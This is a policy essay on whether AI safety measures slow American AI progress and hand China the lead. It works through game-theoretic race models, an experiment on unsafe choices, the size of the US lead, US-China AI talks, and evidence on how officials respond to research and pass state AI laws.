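Without an accident, the careless company covers 7.5 steps in five rounds and the careful one covers 5. If the chance of ruin is 10 percent per round, the careless company survives all five rounds 59 percent of the time, so its average distance is 4.4 steps. If the chance is 5 percent, its average is 5.8 steps. Being careless increases average progress only if the risk is below about 7.8 percent per round. In a ten-round race, that limit falls to about 4 percent because there are more chances for an accident.

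With a 10 percent risk per round, a careless company wins 59 percent of its races against a careful rival. It loses more often than it wins only when the risk exceeds about 13 percent. Between 7.8 and 13 percent, a company that cares only about winning should skip the safety measure, but a public that wants progress should want the company to be careful. If both companies are careless at a 10 percent risk, there is a 17 percent chance that neither finishes.

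Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this conflict with a race model, a mathematical model of rivals who each choose between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
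4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.
5. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. The number e measures enmity: at e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and extra safety helps a team only if it wins. Extra safety also lowers the team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and losing instead of winning leaves the team worse off by es. The race is in equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing its choice, when 1/n = es/μ. Every team then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is lower.

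With two teams, μ = 1 and complete enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do. If every team chose full safety, there would be no disasters and each would win just as often, but any team could then improve its chances of winning by cutting safety slightly. If there are two teams and each values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, both choose full safety without a rule requiring it.

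A race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, the leader then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, because with any more safety the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. At μ = 1 the lead averages a third, so with complete enmity the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. A larger lead leaves more room for precautions, so the actual size of America's lead over China matters.

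The Anh Han and three colleagues ask when a rule would help in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, unsafe companies reach the prize sooner but may lose everything in an accident, and companies gradually copy whichever approach earns more. Suppose unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth far more than anything they earn along the way. Two safe companies share the prize equally, so each gets 0.5. Two unsafe companies also share it, but because they finish sooner it is worth 0.75 to each if neither has an accident. When a safe company faces an unsafe one, the safe company gets nothing and the unsafe one gets 1.5 if it avoids an accident. The result depends on the risk of an accident:

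- **Below 33 percent:** Two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones even after accidents, so a rule requiring safety would make them worse off.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent:** Both would earn more if both were safe. But in an even mix of safe and unsafe companies, the unsafe ones earn more, so others copy them. A rule would help.
- **Above 78 percent:** Safe companies earn more in the same mix, so caution spreads without a rule.

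These limits depend on the assumed speed and prize, so they aren't estimates for real AI companies. They also count only the companies' losses. If an accident hurts bystanders too, a rule becomes worthwhile at a lower risk. Still, the model shows that the delay argument can be right about some rules and wrong about others in the same industry.

### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 340 completed the experiment. They paired the participants, and each played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

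In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

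A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could each expect 61 in the 10 percent group, but only 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Players still had a strong incentive to choose unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race in the 60 percent group, a player facing an always-safe opponent could choose unsafe once, win by half a step and expect about 103 points.

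From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that unsafe choices would be related to a person's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, but found no such relationship.

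The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their model. This group made unsafe choices more often, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

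**The opponent's previous move mattered most.** Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen safe in the previous round and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 83 to 90 percent, depending on the statistical model. That increase would turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent.

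The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. This effect was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

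The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. Even the link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move may not be causal, since choices in each round depended on everything that had happened before. The stakes were a few pounds, whereas executives have far more to gain and lose. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but a company's accident could harm other people.

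Fernández Domingos and Han reasonably conclude that if unsafe choices spread by imitation, governments should help companies make credible commitments and check on each other. But the effect depends on what the companies disclose. Evidence that a rival is being careful might encourage a company to do the same. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay some work if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Evidence of a rival's capabilities could have the opposite effect, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

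### When rules improve both safety and performance

Companies can also invest too little in safety when they work together on a product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer builds the system, and the second company adapts it. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each extra improvement costs more than the last.

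A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rule can reduce safety. Suppose that each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and pays the square of the amount of safety it adds:

| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
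| Developer must add 0.6 and finished product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 of safety, the point at which adding more would cost more than it earns. A rule that the second company must bring the product up to 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the companies' combined safety already exceeds that level, because the developer can now stop spending on safety and leave the required work to the second company. The second company also loses most of its profit.

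Minimum safety levels for both companies avoid this problem. Each company benefits when the other adds safety, but without a rule neither considers the other's benefit, so both do too little. If a rule binds both, each can spend more knowing that the other will too. The product becomes safer and both companies earn more, although each would have opposed a rule that applied only to itself.

Laufer and colleagues then let the companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example, a developer supplies three companies in different fields. Setting a minimum safety level for only those three companies makes two of the products less safe and lowers the total safety of all three. Adding one for the developer prevents this without reducing performance. They find that well-placed rules can increase both safety and performance compared with having no rules.

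These results depend on customers paying for safety, and customers have little reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by other people. If nobody pays for a safeguard, the developer may not have been investing in it anyway, in which case a weak rule could not reduce that investment. A strong rule could still protect the public, but it would probably cost the companies money.

The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so there is no race with a rival, and it covers how well the finished product performs but not how long it took to build. It therefore doesn't show that safety rules speed up AI progress. In the model, though, a rule can improve a product without making the companies that build it worse off, and a law covering only the businesses that adapt AI systems could lead the original developers to do less for safety.

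## Would American safety rules let China take the lead?

American officials have cited the race with China to oppose measures as different as a published safety plan and a pause. For a safety rule to hand China the lead, four things would have to be true:

1. The rule slows American developers by some number of months.
2. Chinese developers carry on at full speed.
3. The delay is longer than the American lead.
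4. Losing the lead does more harm than the rule prevents.

One could drop the third claim and argue only that the rule would shorten the lead. Anyone who makes this weaker argument has to explain why a three-month lead is much worse than a four-month lead.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Every model that has led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These figures seem to end around the end of 2025.

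Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes a much smaller gap. It concludes that the difference in performance "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), with the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 percent.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's index draws on many tests, while Stanford's 2025 edition used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 2.7 percent figure probably comes from there too. Top models score around 1,500 on the site, so a 2.7 percent lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model in roughly 56 percent of comparisons. But two models can write equally good emails even if one is much better at a long programming job, so votes can hide a gap that harder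 tests reveal.

Developers' own figures are less reliable still. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Although Moonshot chose which results to publish, K3 still failed to beat Claude Fable 5, the strongest of these American models, on most of them.

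The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between countries, though people sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. That isn't the American lead, because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are not Chinese. But whenever the best open model is Chinese, the American lead can't be larger than that model's lag.

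Estimates of the gap in months are also rough, because scores rise in jumps and the same difference in scores can look like four months or eight. Epoch AI puts the open models' lag at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

None of these measures isolates hacking, the ability that worries security officials most. American officials have pointed to reports of attackers using Chinese AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Those reports suggest that Chinese models can help an attacker, but they don't show how far the models trail American ones.

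The American lead in chips is much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". The United States also had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, according to an estimate cited by the law professor Gilad Abiri in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). This hardware advantage of years has produced a lead of months in models, and four to seven months is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

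### How much of the lead would a safety measure use up?

The table compares several delays with leads of four months, seven months (Epoch AI's average) and 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum). It assumes that the delays affect only American developers.

| Safety measure | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Almost none | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
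| 30-day test | 1 month | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 30-day test with a 30-day extension | 2 months | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 300% | 171% | 86% |
| Two-year slowdown | 24 months | 600% | 343% | 171% |

The claim that safety rules would give China the lead is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a test. A one-year pause is three times as long as a four-month lead. Even Amodei's "extra year or two" would be enough for China to overtake the United States, unless China slowed down too or the American lead turned out to be unusually long. A 30-day test would leave the United States ahead on any of these estimates, and a requirement to publish a plan would hardly affect its lead.

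Even the 25 percent figure overstates how much a test would slow AI progress, since a test delays a release but not necessarily work on the next model. Comparisons between countries mostly rely on released models, so a test could shrink the published gap by a month even if American researchers stayed as far ahead as before.

The danger is greater if testing delays development itself. In the earlier example of a developer that releases a model every 120 days, waiting for each test cut the pace by a fifth. If every American developer slowed by that much and China kept its pace, the United States would lose a month of its lead every five months. A four-month lead would last 20 months, and a seven-month lead just under three years. An official who worries about China therefore has good reason to insist that testing overlap with other work.

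### How American progress speeds up China's

In these calculations, each country's progress is independent of the other's, but Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They read published research and study open models. They can also put many questions to an American model and train their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

Knowledge also spreads in less deliberate ways. Abiri points out that Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and became the basis for many other models, and that a hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal work the same year. Researchers also carry what they know from job to job. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

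Matching an existing AI model also gets cheaper quickly. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model, with reported training costs of about $6 million, compared with around $100 million for American rivals. Abiri concedes that DeepSeek probably spent far more on development overall.

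If Chinese developers depend on American work, slowing American developers slows Chinese ones too. Suppose the United States has a four-month lead and pauses for a year. At full pace, China would catch up after four months and end the year eight months ahead. But once it caught up, it would have nobody ahead to copy. If its progress then fell to half the usual pace, it would end the year four months ahead. China would still overtake the United States, so this dependence weakens the case against a long pause but doesn't remove it. For shorter delays, it is another reason to think the table overstates the loss.

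Some safety measures could lengthen America's lead. Better protection of a model's weights makes them harder to steal, and delaying a model's release by a month means rivals start copying its answers a month later. Limits on publishing weights would do more to preserve the lead, but they would also take open models away from American researchers and start-ups.

Export controls on chips are meant to slow China directly. The Commerce Department bars Chinese buyers from Nvidia's best processors, and the H200 is the most advanced they can get under licence. TechRadar reports that the department has added restrictions on renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. If controls delay Chinese developers by two months a year and safety testing delays American developers by one month, the American lead grows by a month a year.

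Whether the controls achieve anything like that is disputed. DeepSeek trained its model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American limits. Abiri thinks Chinese engineers learned to do more with less because chips were scarce, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which the firms affected by controls increased their research spending and filed more patents. But research spending and patents don't guarantee finished chips, and Chinese engineers might have found the same efficiencies even with more computing power. Bessent says there have been few orders for the H200 because China is building its own chips. That could mean that the controls no longer matter much, or that China is accepting worse chips now to escape the controls later.

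An official who wants to protect the American lead over China can tighten export controls on chips or security at AI laboratories without rejecting any safety rule. Selling better chips to China might shorten that lead more than spending a month on safety testing would.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI, in one respect more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms with the government and keep to "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, longer than any official test in the United States has taken.

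Reviews later became routine. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri writes that most leading models passed review in weeks once the paperwork was standardised. He cites this record to argue that the picture of China as a regulatory "wild west" is largely a myth.

Yet Beijing also made allowances for speed in the rules. Officials dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, along with a rule that answers be accurate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", but also urged officials to master the most advanced chips and software.

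China's rules apply to products for the public, so a company can train and use a powerful model internally without waiting for approval. They are also mostly about political content, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules show that a Chinese company can withstand delays to its releases, but not that China would slow its research if the United States did.

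### The talks between Washington and Beijing

If both countries adopted the same safety measure, neither would lose its position because of the delay. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about slowing it. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

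Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to make the dialogue a standing arrangement and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this on television, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it was not in any written statement from the talks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

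Some of the topics planned for that round bear on safety rules. A Chinese account, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists a shared scale for classifying risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a larger role for other countries. Bessent expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

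The incident channel may depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't share information it doesn't have. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

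In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri called the channel a good first step but said it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. A joint 30-day test would address the objection that only Americans would wait. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was testing, since a country that only pretended to would gain a month.

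### Abiri's case against the race

Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. In his article, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, then examines three promises made for deregulation.

Abiri argues that nobody can gain a lasting advantage from a burst of speed. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the MATH test.

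Part of that convergence comes from the tests, because two models that can both answer nearly every question will get similar scores even if one is much more capable. Epoch AI's results suggest instead that the United States has kept a short lead since 2023. Abiri is right that a few months of extra speed won't put America permanently out of reach, but staying seven months ahead year after year is still a kind of lasting lead.

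**Faster innovation.** His evidence that good rules needn't slow companies down comes mostly from outside AI development:

- IBM adopted common standards for recording where data comes from, and cut the time it takes to clear outside data for use by 58 percent.
- Britain's financial regulator lets firms try new products under supervision. The scheme reduced the time they needed for authorisation by 40 percent, and firms in it raised 15 percent more funding.
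- The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years.

The British and American examples compare a quick regulator with a slow one, not regulation with none. They are good evidence for setting deadlines and hiring enough reviewers, so they support a better-designed test. IBM's standards made its own data handling more efficient, which is very different from training a frontier model. Abiri also credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla. But that kind of rule requires companies to develop a particular technology, whereas a safety test mostly makes a developer wait.

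Abiri accepts that some rules can do harm. He gives the example of America's Dodd-Frank banking law, which by one estimate raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He concludes that a rule's design matters more than whether there is a rule at all, which fits the evidence better than his statement that the trade-off is "largely illusory".

Abiri thinks racing without rules makes every country less safe. He expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term. He fears that later, frontier models could help modestly funded groups make biological weapons, and rivals will rush to deploy systems they can't control. Since AI capabilities spread within months, a country that develops a dangerous one without safeguards soon puts everyone at risk, including itself. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

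He also thinks people are wrong to describe the competition as a race in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because an AI system that escapes control or helps a terrorist could hurt both. Companies have reason to prefer that description. In a 2025 document, OpenAI both complained about state AI laws and warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

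His argument is stronger for American models, whose safeguards American rules can require, than for Chinese ones. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, a strict American law won't take it off the internet. Much of the case for faster AI development is based on that fear.

### What a lead is good for

A lead gives defenders time. If a new American model can find serious flaws in common software seven months before a Chinese model can, American companies have that long to repair the flaws. Bessent made a similar point in November, when he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

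A short lead could also become more valuable. AI is improving by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points. If AI systems took over much of AI research and the pace doubled, the same lead would be worth about 16. Some strategists think the leader's advantages would then compound until nobody could catch up. If they are right, Abiri's figures from 2024 are a poor guide, because a rival would have only a limited time to catch up. This is the best reason to care about a lead of a few months, though nobody has shown that it will happen.

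The lead may also help with bargaining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks on AI. A president who thought America was losing might see any shared limit as a trap. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A longer lead might therefore make China more willing to accept limits, but it might also make Washington less willing to offer them. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

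If the United States lost the lead, it could regain it. American developers could learn from Chinese research and open models, as Chinese developers now learn from American ones, and the Americans would have more chips to do it with. But Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models once they were ahead.

These benefits give officials a reason to avoid a long pause that China doesn't join, but not much reason to refuse a short test. A lead protects people only if someone uses the time to find and fix dangers, and testing a model before others can copy it is one way to do that. An official who won't use one month of a four-month lead for precautions needs to explain how the other three months will be used.

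## What changes the minds of officials who hold the belief?

Strong evidence can change officials' views of a policy, even when the evidence conflicts with their party's usual position. Researchers have found this on needle exchanges, rent control and other issues, but nobody seems to have tested it on the belief that safety measures delay AI progress. Supporters of a safety measure can also reduce what it requires of companies instead of trying to change that belief. State legislators from both parties have voted for AI rules that require little.

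### Getting an official to look

Officials have to notice evidence before it can change their minds. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what catches a legislator's attention. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank, and presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics.

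One story was about the growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI policy, or attended the webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, compared with the emails that only described the think tank. The two were about equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the plain email, 67 would have engaged with a story and 64 with expert information.

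The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones among both Democrats and Republicans, so competition with China isn't the only way to interest a state legislator in AI. Congress may be different, because public discussion seemed to increase members' attention to AI only when the discussion was about the economy. That finding comes from Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, which compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021.

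A click measures attention, not a change of belief. A legislator who is sure that regulation will help China might click on the China story to find material for a speech. Schiff and Schiff describe stories as "persuasive" in their summary of the experiment, but they didn't measure anyone's opinion before or after the email.

### Evidence that changed officials' views

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed state and local policymakers' opinions on needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Everyone read a short summary of each debate. Some, chosen at random, also read that experts from several universities had concluded that needle exchanges don't increase drug use, genetically modified food is safe to eat, and rent control doesn't increase the overall availability of affordable housing. Lee then asked the policymakers what they thought of the policies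 and how many experts they believed shared each conclusion.

Officials who read the experts' conclusions moved towards them in both their factual beliefs and their policy preferences, whether or not the evidence suited their party. The needle exchange question is the most relevant here because it resembles the argument that safety measures delay AI progress. In both cases, opponents of a measure meant to reduce harm fear a side effect. Evidence that the side effect doesn't occur made officials more favourable to needle exchanges.

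Lee later gave the same information to the people who hadn't seen it and asked for their views again. In *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, Gaines reports that those who had agreed least with the experts changed their views the most. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison. People far from the experts' position had more room to move toward it, and anyone asked the same question before and after seeing an expert opinion can guess which answer the researcher expects.

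Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a later experiment on how much evidence changes officials' views in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* They showed each of 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, focused deterrence (a policing strategy), and stand-your-ground laws on self-defence. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

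Both experiments included rent control. Officials in Lee's became less supportive of it after reading that it doesn't make more affordable housing available, while those in Bergan's became more supportive after reading strong research on it. Each group may have responded sensibly to a different finding. But if officials follow whatever evidence they see, it matters a great deal who chooses that evidence, and a trade group can do so as easily as a safety advocate.

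By Bergan's standard, most of the evidence on how much safety measures delay AI is weak. Anthropic measured the cost of its own filters, the trade group CCIA assumed much of the effect it was estimating, and nobody has collected several large studies of how a 30-day test affects a developer. Experts also haven't agreed on a conclusion like the one Lee gave his respondents. An official who reads this evidence and doesn't change their mind may be judging it correctly.

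Better evidence wouldn't always help supporters of safety measures. An official who learned that a 30-day test hardly slows research might drop his objection to it. If he also learned that the lead over China was four months, he would have a stronger reason to oppose a one-year pause, which would last three times as long.

Bergan and colleagues warn that partisan pressure may be stronger in high-profile debates than in the ones they studied. The debate over AI has become high-profile. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to national politicians as well as local constituents when they set their agendas, and that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them more than other constituents do. A Republican legislator who privately stops believing that safety measures cause delay could therefore still feel pressure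 to follow Trump's position.

### From a changed view to a changed policy

The best evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn study results, valued large studies more than small ones, and updated their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

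According to Columbia Business School, officials attended an information session and took home a printed brief, and the researchers checked what their municipalities were doing 15 to 24 months later. The school puts the increase at 33 percent, which implies that the share of municipalities rose from about 30 to 40 percent.

A reminder letter costs little and brings in money, and no industry lobbies against it. A mayor can also act without first winning over a majority. An American legislator who changes his mind about an AI bill still has to persuade colleagues, and perhaps a governor or president, so the same amount of evidence would probably have less effect on policy.

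### Making the measure lighter

Besides surveying state legislators, Jacobson and colleagues studied how three states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022.

| State and year | Use of AI | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Predicting risk when courts decide whom to release before trial | Open the system's documents to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Analysing videos of job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Broad support from both parties |
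| Illinois, 2021 | The same | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Pricing insurance | Test systems and report the results | Split along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition by police and public schools | Pause new purchases and follow interim rules | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents doubted that anyone could prove this, and one called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead of fairness. The final law still demanded a lot of companies, which must open their risk tools to public inspection with no exception for trade secrets. Even so, a Republican-dominated legislature passed it with no votes against.

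The bail industry helped Chaney. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, was central to drafting the bill and spoke for it at the hearings. Courts that rely on risk scores may release more people without bail, and those companies would then lose customers. An industry that AI threatens can therefore be a useful ally for supporters of regulation, although it may want the rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

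In Illinois, the 2019 bill left committee with no debate and no witnesses. It required only notice and consent, and one Republican representative called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill". Under an amendment two years later, employers that rely solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. Its defenders pointed out that it involved no application, fee or certificate, but some legislators still saw the reporting as an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

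Colorado's insurance law also required testing and reporting. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed despite Republican opposition.

These cases fit the idea that notice and transparency requirements win votes from both parties, while testing and reporting requirements lose Republican votes. But the Illinois amendment and the Colorado insurance bill also dealt with racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, so Republicans may have been voting against the subject as much as the requirements.

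The facial recognition law is an exception to the pattern, because it was the strictest of the five and still won Republican votes. It stopped police and public schools from buying new systems until the state had worked out its policy. Six academics supported the bill, and the only two witnesses who opposed it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The Colorado police chiefs' association also encouraged a pause. The law restricted public agencies rather than private firms, which probably made it easier for Republicans to accept. Legislators can evidently vote for an outright delay in adoption if they trust the people asking for it and their usual business allies don't object.

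Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted notice requirements because they implicitly approved the use of AI or kept stronger rules away, while Democrats may have seen them as a first step towards those rules. The study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often lighter bills fail anyway, as Utah's disclosure bill did after the White House called it unfixable. The cases also concern how businesses and agencies use AI, and the objections were about burden, not slower AI progress. California's governor accepted a lighter frontier bill after vetoing a heavier one, which is closer to the question but only one case.

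### Proposals designed to avoid delay

Some proposals are meant to avoid the argument about delay by requiring things that take almost no time. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, favours what he calls a Pareto principle for AI regulation, after the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of the results. He wants lawmakers to rely mainly on procedural duties, such as recording how a model performs and telling regulators about its risks. He prefers these to rules about what kind of AI a company may build, because such rules limit innovation more directly.

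The legislation he sees as a model includes California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to keep testing records and inform the authorities of potential risks. He also likes the approach of California's Senate Bill 813, which would set safety standards and let a company use certification as evidence in court that it had taken reasonable care. This would give developers a reason to meet the standards without making them wait for permission to release a model.

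Herbosch adds that American companies selling in Europe may already have to document their work under the AI Act, so a similar American duty would cost them less. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the costs he says are low. Most of his analysis is about liability and discrimination law, where records help a victim prove a case. Records are less useful against a catastrophe that would leave few people able to sue.

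Other proposals reduce the burden in different ways:

- **Voluntary testing.** Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* suggests a voluntary trial period. A company whose new model can do something significantly new could let the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine it.
- **Short incident reports.** The Federation of American Scientists proposes forms that allow a company to give as much information as possible but require as little as possible.
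- **Tests only before release.** An opinion piece, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), would let research and investment continue at full speed and hold back only the release of new models until they pass safety tests. It compares this to drug testing.

Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, wants safety work without a slowdown. In March, he praised the White House's proposals to Congress for addressing public concerns "without smothering innovation" (Castro 2026, *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*). *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center in September, is his response to calls for pacing. He argues that nobody has an empirical basis for putting the chance of human extinction at 10 percent. People can measure the risks of fraud, cyberattacks and misbehaving agents, so he wants companies and governments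 to test models for dangerous abilities, contain and monitor them, and improve security.

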